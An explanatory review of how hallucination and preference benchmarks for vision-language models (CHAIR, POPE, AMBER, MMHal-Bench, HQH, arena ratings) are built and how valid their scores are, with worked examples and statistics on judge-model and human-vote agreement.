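# Do benchmarks for hallucination and human preference in vision-language models measure what they claim?

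## How hallucination and preference benchmarks work, and what makes a score valid

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. People use such models to caption photographs, read charts and answer questions about pictures. Most of them join a vision encoder, which converts the image into numbers, to a large language model, which writes the answer. Li, Du and colleagues (2023) describe the usual training process in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. Developers train the two parts separately, align them on captioned images, and then train the combined model on instructions about pictures.

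The language model can write from what it has learned about which things usually go together, even when the picture shows something else. Researchers call the result hallucination, meaning content in an answer that contradicts the image or has no support in it. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example, in which models are asked the gender of a motorcycle's rider but the photograph shows a motorcycle with no rider. LLaVA, an early open vision-language model, answered that the rider was a woman, and a version with further training answered that the rider was a man. Either answer would sound fine to someone who could not see the photograph, but both lack grounding, the dependence of an answer on what the image shows.

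*A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) divides hallucinations into errors about objects (apples described as peaches), attributes (a clock described with the wrong shape and color) and the scene (an object described as "to the right of" another when it is to the left). It also includes errors of world knowledge, such as mistaking the Louvre for the Egyptian pyramids. The benchmarks below mostly test whether a model's output agrees with the image.

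Developers rank vision-language models with two kinds of benchmark. Hallucination benchmarks measure how often a model describes things that are not in the image. Preference benchmarks measure how often people, or a model judging in their place, prefer one model's answers to another's. Either kind can be closed-ended, where the model chooses from a fixed set of answers such as yes or no, or open-ended, where it writes free text that is then scored.

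### Counting invented objects in captions

The oldest measure still in wide use is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues introduced in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018). They introduced it because the standard caption metrics, which compare a caption with captions written by people, often fail to penalize invented objects. Their opening example is a photograph of a woman on the phone, with no bench in the picture. One captioning system wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", and another wrote much the same without the bench. Two of the three standard metrics gave the caption with the bench the higher score.

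CHAIR starts from a list of what the image contains. COCO, a photo collection that many vision benchmarks draw on, has labels for 80 kinds of object. A program splits the caption into words, turns plurals into singulars and maps synonyms onto the 80 kinds, so that "player" counts as a person. An object counts as present if it appears in COCO's labels or in the captions that people wrote for the image. Rohrbach and colleagues found that they needed both sources. People leave things out of captions, while COCO labels dining tables and misses the coffee tables that people also call tables. The score has two versions, and lower is better in both:

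- **Per object:** invented objects ÷ all objects mentioned
- **Per caption:** captions with at least one invented object ÷ all captions

The bench caption mentions a person, a phone and a bench. The bench is invented, so the caption scores 1/3 (0.33) per object and 1 per caption. The caption without the bench scores 0 on both. Together, the two captions score 1/5 per object, because one of the five objects mentioned is invented, and 1/2 per caption, because one of the two captions contains an invented object.

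The gap between the two versions' scores widens as captions get longer. Suppose a model invents one in twenty of the objects it mentions, and the errors are independent. The chance that a caption contains an error is then 14% if it mentions three objects and 64% if it mentions twenty. This affects comparisons across years, because the captions of 2018 averaged about nine words, whereas *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) computes CHAIR on detailed descriptions of up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words).

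CHAIR also doesn't count omissions or errors about anything other than objects. A caption reading just "a woman" would get a perfect score of zero, and so would one that gave the phone the wrong color.

### Yes-or-no questions about objects

Li and colleagues tried CHAIR on the vision-language models of 2023 and found that scores changed with the wording of the prompt. LLaVA's per-object score ranged from 10.5% to 18.8% across four near-synonymous prompts for a short caption. Their alternative, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), replaces captions with yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?"

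Neuhaus and Hein (2025), who found a fair number of wrong labels in the benchmark, set out its construction clearly in *RePOPE*. The common version uses 500 COCO images with six questions each. Three questions concern objects that the labels list, and three concern objects that they do not. One of three rules picks the absent objects:

- **Random:** any three objects that the labels do not list for the image
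- **Popular:** the three most frequent objects in the whole dataset that this image lacks
- **Adversarial:** the three absent objects that most often appear alongside the objects in the image

For a photograph of a desk with a laptop and a keyboard but no mouse, the random rule might produce a question about a zebra, while the adversarial rule would probably produce one about the mouse. Li and colleagues based the harder rules on patterns they had seen in captions. About half of the invented objects were among the ten most common objects in COCO. In pictures with a dining table, more than half were among the ten objects that most often appear with one.

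Each rule yields 3,000 questions, half of them with the correct answer yes. Those 1,500 yes-questions are the same in all three sets, so any difference between the sets comes from the absent objects. Five numbers summarize the answers:

- **Accuracy:** the share of all questions that the model answers correctly
- **Precision:** the share of the model's yes answers that are correct
- **Recall:** the share of questions with the correct answer yes to which the model answers yes
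- **F1:** 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is POPE's main score
- **Yes-rate:** the share of all questions that the model answers with yes

The table shows how these behave, using the counts that Neuhaus and Hein published for two open-weight models on the original labels. The last row adds a hypothetical model that always answers yes.

| Model and question set | Correct yes | False yes | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Yes-rate |
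|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B, random | 1,402 | 60 | 94.7% | 95.9% | 93.5% | 94.7% | 48.7% |
| InternVL2.5-26B, adversarial | 1,402 | 361 | 84.7% | 79.5% | 93.5% | 85.9% | 58.8% |
| PaliGemma2-3B, random | 1,195 | 10 | 89.5% | 99.2% | 79.7% | 88.4% | 40.2% |
| PaliGemma2-3B, adversarial | 1,195 | 64 | 87.7% | 94.9% | 79.7% | 86.6% | 42.0% |
| Always yes, any set | 1,500 | 1,500 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 100% | 66.7% | 100% |

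InternVL2.5-26B leads by six points of F1 on the random set but trails slightly on the adversarial one. It answers yes more readily, which causes few errors when the absent object is unlikely in the scene, such as a zebra, but many more when it is plausible, such as the missing mouse. A model's POPE score therefore means little unless the set is specified.

The 2023 tests include a real case like the one in the last row. MultiModal-GPT said yes to every popular and adversarial question and so earned an F1 of 66.7. A model that always said no would have the same accuracy, 50%, but an F1 of zero, because it would have no correct yes answers. F1 computed this way penalizes always saying no much more than always saying yes, which is why Li and colleagues report the yes-rate beside it.

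### Broader tests: AMBER, HallusionBench and OpenCHAIR

AMBER, from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), extends both methods without a judge model (a model that scores answers in place of a person). It has 1,004 images with labels for 337 kinds of object, and 14,216 yes-or-no questions about existence, attributes and whether two objects touch. Models must also describe every image, and AMBER scores the descriptions with CHAIR and three other metrics. "Cover" is the share of the labeled objects that the description mentions, "Hal" is the share of descriptions with any invented object, and "Cog" is the share of mentioned objects that annotators had listed in advance as likely inventions. The overall score is the average of F1 and one minus CHAIR.

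CHAIR doesn't account for objects that a description omits, so Cover measures the share of labeled objects that the description mentions. Which of OpenAI's GPT-4V and Alibaba's Qwen-VL hallucinates less depends on whether one counts objects or descriptions. GPT-4V invented 4.6% of the objects it mentioned and Qwen-VL 5.5%, but 30.7% of GPT-4V's descriptions contained an invented object, compared with 23.6% of Qwen-VL's. Cover helps explain the difference because GPT-4V mentioned 67% of the labeled objects and Qwen-VL 49%, which gave GPT-4V more chances to make a mistake.

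For AMBER's yes-or-no questions, Wang and colleagues compute precision and recall on the "no" answers, whereas POPE uses the "yes" answers. mPLUG-Owl, which almost always answers "yes", has an F1 of 68 on POPE's random set and 19 on AMBER. The questions differ, but the formula explains most of the gap. If POPE's F1 were computed on the "no" answers, mPLUG-Owl would score about 13.

HallusionBench consists of yes-or-no questions that human experts wrote in pairs. *DreamRealm* (Cui, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reports that 178 of the 1,129 questions have no image. A judge model compares each answer with a detailed reference and marks it correct, incorrect or unclear. "Unclear" earns credit on the questions without an image, presumably because admitting ignorance is a proper answer there.

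According to *Measuring the Measurers* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), OpenCHAIR extends the CHAIR metric to an open vocabulary, so it can count invented objects outside COCO's 80 categories.

### A judge model in place of a formula: MMHal-Bench

Word matching cannot grade the motorcycle answer, because it maps "woman" onto "person" and misses the real mistake, which is accepting that there is a rider. Sun and colleagues built MMHal-Bench for such open-ended answers. It has 96 questions, one for each combination of eight question types (such as counting, spatial relations and questions about absent objects) and twelve topics. They chose questions that made one version of LLaVA hallucinate, and report that other models had trouble with them too.

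The judge was OpenAI's GPT-4, used through an interface that at the time accepted only text, so it never saw the image. It read the question, the model's answer, a list of the types of object in the image and a human-written reference answer. It scored each answer from 0 to 6, and an answer below 3 counts as hallucinated. Papers report the mean score, the share of answers below 3 (the hallucination rate), or both.

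MMHal-Bench has 96 questions, so each answer moves the hallucination rate by about one percentage point. Cui and colleagues report that their training cut the rate of the model Qwen3.5-9B from 47.9% to 27.1%, a drop from 46 hallucinated answers to 26. The mean score can also rise without the hallucination rate falling. In *MM-RLHF* (2025), preference training raised a LLaVA model's mean score from 3.22 to 4.08 while its hallucination rate stayed at 38.5%. Sun and colleagues warn that short or evasive answers can score well on their benchmark, and they advise using it together with a test of general answer quality.

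### Which of these are still in use

All of these benchmarks are old by the standards of late 2026, and the models first tested on them are long out of date, but most of the benchmarks are still in use. Cui and colleagues (2026) use HallusionBench, AMBER, MMHal-Bench and the per-caption version of CHAIR. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) use POPE, AMBER and MMHal-Bench in *Staying VIGILant*, though they note that the best models have begun to saturate POPE. Neither paper lists OpenCHAIR among its tests.

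*Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) applies a scheme similar to POPE's to Pascal VOC, another photo collection, with 20 kinds of object. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains a model on about 160,000 questions and answers in POPE's own format, tests it on POPE's popular set, and equates the higher accuracy with fewer hallucinations. The model may hallucinate less, but practice with a question format can also raise a score, and accuracy alone cannot separate the two effects.

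### Preference pairs and how judges compare answers

Preference benchmarks are built from preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same image and prompt and a label for the one that people prefer. Sun and colleagues collected 10,000 pairs for about $3,000. Crowdworkers saw the image, the conversation and both answers, and had to choose the answer with fewer hallucinations or, if the two tied, the more helpful one. Workers who picked the answer they liked better would have produced different labels for the same answers, so the meaning of "preferred" depends on the instructions workers receive.

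Developers use such pairs for training as well as for testing. A reward model is a model that learns to predict which answer people prefer. It gives every answer a number r, and training minimizes

loss = −log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(other answer)),

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The value of σ is the probability that the reward model assigns to the human choice. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a lead of 2 for the preferred answer gives about 0.88. Only the difference enters the formula, so a high reward means "better than the alternatives" and never "free of hallucinations". Preference training then adjusts a vision-language model so that it produces preferred answers more often, either by pursuing a high reward or by learning from the pairs directly.

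Human and machine judges evaluate answers in two main ways. In pointwise judging, used in MMHal-Bench, the judge scores one answer at a time. This gives an absolute measure, such as the share of answers with a hallucination, but the judge has to apply the same standard to every answer. In pairwise judging, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one, and arena ratings turn many such votes into a ranking. Comparing answers is easier than grading them, but a false answer can win if the other is also false. Some tests combine the two methods. In LLaVA-Bench, GPT-4 rates a model's answer alongside one from a text-only GPT-4, and the benchmark reports the ratio of the two ratings. A model can therefore score above 100%, as one did in experiments by Sun and colleagues, with 110% on complex questions.

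The term "preference benchmark" covers two kinds of test. The first ranks models on a leaderboard, using the same judge for all of them. The second tests judges on a fixed set of answer pairs that people have labeled with their preferences. Each judge's score is the share of pairs on which it picks the answer that people picked, so random guessing would score 50% on average.

Sun and colleagues ran a small check of this second sort on MMHal-Bench. For answers by two models, GPT-4 agreed with people 94% of the time on whether a hallucination was present. In *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024), researchers reviewed wins and losses that recurred in their own experiments and disagreed with the benchmark's score in about 20% of cases. The two figures do not strictly conflict, since the first concerns yes-or-no verdicts on two early models and the second concerns scores for a hand-picked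 set of cases. But they suggest that a judge's agreement rate measured on one set of answers may not hold for answers from new models.

### Four ways to test a test

Yan and colleagues audited six hallucination benchmarks for reliability and validity, with the method psychologists use to check whether an intelligence test measures intelligence. Reliability, which has two forms, means that repeated or reworded versions of a test give the same result. Validity, which also has two forms, means that the test measures what its makers say it measures.

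*Test-retest reliability* is agreement between two runs of the same test. Yan and colleagues run the same models twice with different random seeds (numbers that determine a program's random choices) and correlate the two lists of scores. A correlation of 1 means that the lists line up perfectly, and 0 means that one list does not help predict the other.

*Parallel-forms reliability* is agreement between scores on a test and on a reworded version of it. The researchers rephrase requests for captions and turn yes-or-no questions into their negatives, which flips the correct answers. This can expose a model that always says yes. The correct answer to every existence question in AMBER is no, so such a model would score 0% on every run, with perfect test-retest reliability, but 100% on the negated version.

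*Content validity* is the share of test items that have a correct reference answer and a question about the intended kind of hallucination. People estimate it by checking a sample of items. Wrong labels in COCO lower the content validity of any test that relies on them.

*Criterion validity* is how closely a test's scores follow a trusted standard, here human ratings. To measure it, people mark content in the models' answers that does not fit the image, and researchers correlate the results with the automatic scores.

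Correlations of this kind ignore any shift that affects all models equally. If an automatic test scored every model ten points higher than human raters did, criterion validity would still be 1. The correlations also depend on how widely the models vary in quality. Very good models are easy to tell from very bad ones, so a test that separates them can have a high correlation even if it ranks the models near the top in the wrong order, and those are the models that buyers and developers compare.

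Agreement with human judgment also depends on whether researchers compare models or individual answers. Yan and colleagues compare whole models. Rohrbach and colleagues tested whether a metric agrees with people about individual captions of the same image, which is harder. The correlation between CIDEr, a standard caption metric, and human ratings was 0.28, and adding CHAIR raised it to 0.32. A score that poorly predicts how people rate a single answer can still predict a model's average rating over thousands of answers reasonably well. "Human judgment" can also mean either raters looking for errors or voters picking the answer they like, and a benchmark may agree with one group but not the other.

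People who work with these scores disagree about them. Some think automatic scores are good enough because they are cheap, repeatable and close enough to human ratings to tell better models from worse. Others think human votes are the right standard, since the models exist to serve people and no formula captures everything that makes an answer useful. Skeptics argue that many of the scores measure something else, such as a model's tendency to answer yes, the length of its captions or a pleasing style.

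## The case for automatic scores

People who build automatic benchmarks start from how long human evaluation takes. For *CapArena* (2025), Cheng, Song and colleagues asked graduate students to choose the better of two detailed image captions. Each comparison took 142 seconds on average, so the full set of 6,522 took about 257 hours. The ranking covers 14 models and a set of human-written captions, which means each was compared about 870 times, and adding another model in the same way would take around 34 hours. In the automatic version, CapArena-Auto, a judge model compares a new model's captions with those of three baseline models on 600 test items. A run costs $4, and the resulting ranking has a 94.3% correlation with the human one.

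Public voting takes longer still. Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) report in *VisionArena* that a new model there needs days or weeks to collect enough votes for a stable rank. A developer choosing among ten trial versions of a model cannot wait that long for each.

People also disagree with each other. Cheng, Song and colleagues first asked annotators for scores from 1 to 5, but gave up because the scores matched too poorly. When they asked for comparisons between pairs instead, different annotators agreed on 78% of 400 repeated comparisons. Three experts who labeled 100 comparisons for Chou and colleagues agreed 77% of the time excluding ties and 59% including them. If people agree only this often, a judge model that matches a person on three comparisons in four is about as good as a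 second person.

Some judge models also give very consistent verdicts when they repeat a comparison. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judge about 500 pairs of text answers three times, and it gave the same verdict on each pair all three times. A consistent judge can still be wrong, but a fixed judge scores new and old models on the same terms, which a changing crowd of voters cannot do.

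### Why many rough verdicts can give a good ranking

A judge that often errs on single answers can still rank models well if its errors are random. Suppose model A hallucinates in 30% of its answers and model B in 20%, and the judge gets one verdict in ten wrong, whichever model wrote the answer. It will report hallucinations in 34% of A's answers (27% correctly and 7% wrongly) and in 26% of B's. Both rates are too high, and the gap shrinks from ten points to eight, but the ranking is still correct.

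With a limited number of answers, luck can still reverse the order. The standard error of a measured rate p over n answers is

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n),

so four times as many answers halve it. For the gap between A and B, the standard error is 6.5 points with 100 answers per model, 3.2 with 400 and 1.6 with 1,600. An eight-point gap could easily vanish in the first case and almost never in the last.

Now suppose that A writes in a confident style and the judge misses half of A's hallucinations but otherwise errs as before. The measured rate is then 22% for A and still 26% for B. A now appears better by four points, although it is the worse model, and testing more answers makes this wrong ranking more likely. The table gives the chance that the test ranks A above B in each case, assuming the two models' results are independent.

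| Answers per model | Random errors only | Judge overlooks half of A's hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11% | 75% |
| 400 | 0.7% | 91% |
| 1,600 | under 0.001% | 99.6% |

An error that shifts every model's score equally doesn't change their ranking, so a benchmark's builders only need to show that the judge's mistakes don't depend much on which model wrote the answer.

There is evidence that automatic judges can rank models well even when their individual verdicts are mediocre. *WILDVISION* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4V's verdicts with votes on its own arena for vision-language models. GPT-4V matched about 78% of votes when the only options were the left or the right answer, and 58% with a third option for ties and pairs of bad answers. Yet the paper's automatic benchmark, with the newer GPT-4o as judge, ranked models much as the arena did, with a Spearman correlation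 (a measure of agreement between two rankings) of 0.94. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) reports the same pattern for text-only mathematics problems, where judges that got about 20% of single comparisons wrong still ranked models consistently by performance. It advises against relying on individual verdicts in fields such as law and health care.

Han and Kim's results go further, though they too cover only text. Five judge models rejudged 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among nine models. Human votes clearly favored one side in 23 pairs of models. Two inexpensive judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, each recovered the human result on 22 of those pairs from samples of 25 comparisons. On eight pairs, human votes needed samples of 50 or more. Each vote reflects one visitor's taste and attention that day, so a judge whose preferences resemble the average voter's can reach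 the same result from fewer comparisons than human voters need.

### Reproducing a live leaderboard

Chou and colleagues built VisionArena-Bench to predict how a vision-language model would rank on Chatbot Arena. They grouped English single-question conversations by topic and drew 500 prompts evenly from the groups. For each prompt, GPT-4o compares the tested model's answer with GPT-4 Turbo's on a five-point preference scale. It judges each pair twice with the order swapped, in case it favors whichever answer comes first. The benchmark then converts these verdicts into ratings with the same statistical model that Chatbot Arena uses for its votes.

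They compared the VisionArena-Bench results with the live leaderboard of October 23, 2024, which was based on more than 100,000 votes, and did the same for Lu and colleagues' WildVision-Bench. WildVision-Bench also uses 500 user prompts and GPT-4o as judge, but its fixed opponent is Claude 3 Sonnet. Across 16 models, the Spearman correlation with the leaderboard was 97.3% for VisionArena-Bench and 80.2% for WildVision-Bench.

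Another measure, Kendall's correlation, was 89.7% for VisionArena-Bench and 69.2% for WildVision-Bench. It is easier to interpret because it depends on how many pairs of models the benchmark and the leaderboard put in the same order. Sixteen models form 120 pairs, so VisionArena-Bench ordered roughly 6 pairs differently from the leaderboard, and WildVision-Bench roughly 18.

VisionArena-Bench had an advantage because its prompts come from the platform whose leaderboard it predicts. WildVision-Bench did much better when predicting its own platform's leaderboard, with a correlation of 0.94 with the WildVision arena. The sets of models also differed, so the prompts may not explain the whole drop. The choice of opponent model apparently doesn't explain it, because Chou and colleagues got the same Spearman correlation when they used Claude 3 Sonnet instead. A developer can reasonably use either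 benchmark to guess how a model will do on the matching arena, but the correlation may not hold for other users.

These correlations also do not directly concern hallucination. Chou and colleagues stress that their benchmark measures what people prefer, and that voters may or may not consider factual accuracy.

### Giving the judge something to check against

A judge needs less skill when it is given criteria for a good answer. *MLLM-Bench* (Ge, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 420 questions about images, and volunteers wrote one to three criteria for each. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, sees the image, the question, the criteria and two answers, one of which always comes from LLaVA-v1.5-13B, a moderately strong model. In one photograph, a woman stands between the basketball players Yao Ming and Shaquille O'Neal, and the question is how tall she is. The criteria give a range of 165 to 175 centimeters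 and call for a comparison with the two men. One model answered about three feet and another "around 5 feet or less", and the judge preferred the second answer.

Four students voted on 252 of these comparisons to check the judge. The judge agreed with the student majority 88.02% of the time with the criteria and 82.80% without them. Pairs of students agreed with each other 80% to 88% of the time.

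Both of the judge's figures leave out many comparisons, presumably those in which the judge or the students did not pick a winner. The judge agreed with the students in 147 of 167 comparisons (88.02%) with criteria and 154 of 186 (82.80%) without them. The criteria reduced the disagreements from 32 to 20, but they also reduced the agreements by seven. Part of the improvement seems to come from the judge not choosing between two bad answers. In one example, the question is by what percentage a company's income rose, and the reference answer is 12.78%. One answer showed its working and reached 43.816%, while the other gave only the number 240.28. The judge chose the first without criteria, but with them it picked neither because both were wrong.

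The comparisons were also rather lopsided, because they set LLaVA-v1.5-13B against three models, two of them much weaker. Ge and colleagues also ran the benchmark with a second judge, Claude 3 Opus, which preferred LLaVA-v1.5-13B in 79% of the decided comparisons with those three. A judge that always picked LLaVA-v1.5-13B, without reading anything, might have agreed with the students nearly that often. The 88% agreement is still better than that, but by less than it seems. More encouragingly, the two judges ranked nine models in nearly the same order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.95.

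Google DeepMind uses a similar method on a larger scale. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes FACTS Multimodal, the part of its factuality tests that uses images. For each of about 1,500 questions, people listed the relevant facts and marked the essential ones. An answer counts as accurate only if the judge finds that it covers the essential facts and doesn't contradict the list, common knowledge or the image. One description of a mural covered all four essential facts but failed because it said the artist's name was in white letters inside the mural, when the name is in black letters below it.

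This judge did less well when compared with people. The rank correlation between judge and people was 0.64 for the share of essential facts that an answer covered. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues then turned coverage into pass or fail and computed the macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for passes and fails. The macro F1 was 72.3% for coverage and 78.2% for contradictions. Both figures are lower than the 88% from MLLM-Bench, but macro F1 is a stricter measure, because a judge that always gives the more common verdict scores badly on it.

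The judge was also harsher than people. When it reported a contradiction, people agreed in only 63% of cases, and it passed only 64% of the answers that people thought covered the facts. The published precision and recall imply that it reported contradictions in about 35% of cases, compared with 28% for people, and passed about 44% of answers on coverage, compared with 56% for people. The top score on the leaderboard, 46.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, therefore probably underestimates how often that model answers accurately.

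If the judge is equally harsh on every model, the ranking stays the same. The leaderboard's margins of error are about ±3.5 points, so Gemini 2.5 Pro is virtually tied with Gemini 3 Pro (46.1%) and GPT-5 (44.1%). All three are far ahead of Grok 4 (25.7%). Small differences in the judge's errors between models could reorder the top three, but the differences would have to be large for Grok 4 to catch up.

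Agreement is highest when the judge has the fewest decisions to make. *PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models go along with a false assumption. In one example, a photograph shows a person on a bench with a newspaper, and the question is whether "the magazine" is in the upper or lower half of the picture. A good answer points out that there is no magazine. The judge, Qwen3.5-Flash, only has to decide whether the answer rejects the assumption.

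The researchers graded 200 answers themselves without seeing the judge's labels, and agreed with it on 95.5%. On the 50 answers to questions like the one about the magazine, they agreed on 92%. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 81% to 97%. But the ten models' accuracy on these questions ranged from 2% to 75%, so even a judge that agreed with the researchers only 81% of the time could tell the best models from the worst.

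### Two small tasks instead of one grade

In their wider audit of hallucination benchmarks, Yan and colleagues argue that judge models are bad at grading *how much* an answer hallucinates. A grade like MMHal-Bench's requires the judge to weigh different kinds of mistake against each other. Their benchmark, HQH (High-Quality Hallucination Benchmark), replaces the grade with two simpler tasks. It has 4,000 open-ended questions, 500 for each of eight subjects such as color, counting and spatial relations. GPT-4o judges the answers from text alone.

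1. **Main answer:** The judge compares the main answer with the reference and decides whether they mean the same thing.
2. **Extra claims:** The judge counts any further claims that contradict what is in the image.

Suppose that the question is what color a bus is, and the reference is "red". Four models answer as follows:

- "Red" has a correct main answer and no false extras.
- "Red, with a man waving from the window" has a correct main answer and one false extra, if there is no man.
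- "Blue" has a wrong main answer and no false extras.
- "Blue, parked beside a fountain" has a wrong main answer and one false extra, if there is no fountain.

As a test set, these four answers have a main hallucination rate of 2/4 and an average of 0.5 false extras. The overall hallucination rate is 3/4 because it counts every answer with either kind of mistake.

Separating the tasks can change which model looks better. GLM-4V-9B and GPT-4o got the main answer wrong about equally often, in 32.1% and 33.0% of cases. A test that checked only the main answer would have missed that GLM-4V-9B added 0.44 false claims per answer, twice as many as GPT-4o. GLM-4V-9B's overall rate was 42.2%, compared with 37.0% for GPT-4o.

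Across the models that Yan and colleagues tested, HQH's scores had a correlation of 0.956 with human ratings, compared with 0.752 for MMHal-Bench's graded scores. GPT-4o judged both, so a better judge model cannot explain the difference. Better questions might explain it, since the two benchmarks have none in common. Yan and colleagues also designed the measure on which their own benchmark did well, and recruited the human raters from their own institute. Their explanation is plausible, but a cleaner test would apply both scoring methods to the same answers.

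### What the case assumes

A judge that relies on a reference can be no better than that reference, and good references take a lot of work to write. For MLLM-Bench, volunteers checked each other's items in three rounds and revised the criteria for 133 items in the first, 56 in the second and 24 in the third. In PVFH-Bench, 2 of 43 objects that the labels listed as present failed a human check, as did 1 of 114 listed as absent. Automatic scoring thus moves much of the human labor to the start, so developers do it once instead of repeating it for every new model.

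The question also has to be narrow enough to have one right verdict, and even then a model can give an ambiguous answer. When Wang, Cui and colleagues regraded all the answers in PVFH-Bench with GPT-5.4-mini instead of Qwen3.5-Flash, the scores of seven of the ten models moved by less than one point. Seed-2.0-Lite lost 4.55 points and fell from second place to fourth. It often answered that the object was absent but then gave a location, either of something similar or of where the object would have been. Qwen3.5-Flash graded such answers more leniently than GPT-5.4-mini, and it is hard to say that either was wrong.

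Most importantly, the errors must not favor some models over others. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) points out that averaging scores or combining several judges works only if the judges are perfect or their errors cancel out. Cheng, Song and colleagues found a clear bias in METEOR, an older formula that compares a caption's words with those of a reference. Its scores matched human judgments of single captions fairly well, but it ranked the models badly because it consistently scored some too high and others too low. Even a small bias of this kind can reorder the top models without changing the overall correlation much, a problem that *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) also raises for search systems.

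The other three judges in Han and Kim's experiment show how much depends on this assumption. GPT-6 Luna failed to recover the human result on 16 of the 23 pairs with samples of up to 100 comparisons. Claude Opus 5.5 failed on 8 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 6, although both are larger than Haiku 4.5, which failed on one. Han and Kim attribute these failures to bias, which more verdicts cannot fix. A developer without human votes might try to catch a biased judge by using a second judge, but could not tell from their agreement whether both judges were good or only one was.

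## The case for human votes, and how far style sways them

Developers check automatic judges against human votes, so many people see the votes as the real standard and the judges as a cheaper substitute. Their case starts from how an arena works. Visitors ask about their own pictures, then vote for one of two answers, call a tie or mark both as bad. They learn which models wrote the answers only after voting, so brand names can't sway them, and they have a reason to care about the choice because they asked the question.

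Votes also cover questions that fixed tests leave out. POPE tests whether a model can tell if an object, such as a chair, is in a photograph. Users in Chou and colleagues' VisionArena data wanted help with homework, handwriting, diagrams and jokes, and most of their questions required reading text in the image. Many such requests have no single right answer that a benchmark's builders could write down in advance. Voters can also weigh mistakes by how much they matter. Someone who photographs a bus timetable needs the right departure time and may not care if the answer gets the color of the sign wrong. A count of false claims treats the two mistakes alike. If preference is simply what people reveal when they choose, a benchmark whose results keep conflicting with their choices is measuring the wrong thing.

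### From votes to ratings

Arenas turn votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking contestants by the results of pairwise contests. Each vision-language model gets one rating, R, and the chance that a voter prefers model A's answer to model B's is

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400)).

A program searches for the ratings that make the actual votes most probable. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, runs the largest ranking of this kind for images. In the March 13 version (Arena, 2026), the top model was rated 1288 and the ninth 1248. A 40-point lead gives the top model a chance of 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−0.1)), or about 56%, of winning a vote between the two, so voters would still prefer the ninth model's answer about 44% of the time. Against the last of the 102 models, rated 883, the top model's chance is 91%. Even with 694,202 votes, the margins of error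 of the top four models overlapped.

Like a reward model's scores, these ratings are purely relative. If every model halved its hallucinations overnight, they might not move at all.

The formula also estimates the results of comparisons that nobody made. A lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A has a 76% chance of beating C, even if no visitor saw the two side by side. An arena with 102 models has 5,151 possible pairs, so it needs this shortcut. The shortcut assumes that one number describes a model on every kind of question. A model that writes good captions but misreads charts will rise or fall in the ranking with the share of visitors who ask for captions.

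### How closely voters agree with experts

Chou and colleagues released 30,000 of these comparisons, or battles, which took place between February and September 2024. They cover 17 models, all long out of date, and come from about 14,000 users. To check the votes, the researchers sampled five English battles for each pair of models, and four doctoral students picked the answers they preferred. The students labeled 516 battles in total. Ratings computed from their labels correlated at 0.88 with those computed from the users' votes.

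On the smaller set of 100 battles, experts agreed with each other 77% of the time and users agreed with experts 72% of the time, again leaving out ties. A five-point gap on so few battles could easily be due to chance. *Search Arena* (2025), which applied the same kind of voting to models that search the web, similarly found that users and experts agreed on 68% of battles without ties.

Chance probably lowered the correlation of 0.88, because each model appeared in only about 60 of the battles that the students labeled. But the wide range of models, from Gemini 1.5 Pro, then among the best, to the small Phi 3 Vision, probably raised it. On balance, the results suggest that ordinary visitors vote much as an expert would.

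However, the students were also stating preferences, and Chou and colleagues did not ask them to check the answers for false claims. If a long, confident caption impresses both students and visitors, the two groups will agree about it whether or not it is true.

### Taking style out of the ratings

One question in the VisionArena data, about which line on a transport map connects two places, shows why a preferred answer need not be true. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered the Bullet line, GPT-4o the Midnight line and Gemini 1.5 Pro the Sunrise line, and all three were wrong. A voter who did not trace the lines on the map could only have chosen by how the answers read. Chou and colleagues drew their hard examples, including this one, from conversations in which the user had marked both answers as bad, so the person who asked was not fooled.

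To find out how much the look of an answer sways voters, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang extended the rating formula in 2024, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. They measured four features of each answer: its length and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For length, the difference between two answers is

z = (length of A − length of B) ÷ (length of A + length of B).

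Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02 on this scale, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The formula for a vote then becomes

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ·z),

where σ is the same squeezing function that reward models use, β is a model's rating on a smaller scale, and γ is the pull of a style feature on voters, with one such term for each feature. The program estimates β and γ together from the votes. The adjusted ranking uses only β, and so shows how the models would compare if their answers did not differ in the measured features. This adjustment is known as style control.

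Length affected votes on text answers far more than any other style feature. Controlling for style moved the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B in the rankings.

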